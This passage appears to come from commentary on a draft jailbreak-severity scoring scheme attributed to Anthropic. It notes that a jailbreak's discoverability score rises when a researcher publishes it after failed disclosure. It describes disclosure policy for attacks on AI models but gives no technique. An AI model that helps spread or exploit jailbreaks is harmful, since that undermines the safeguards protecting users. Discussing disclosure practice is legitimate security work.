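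The discoverability score can also change while a developer is working on a fix. In Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero for discoverability, and a public one gets the maximum. A researcher who posts a jailbreak on X because no developer will accept the report therefore raises its rating without changing what it can do.
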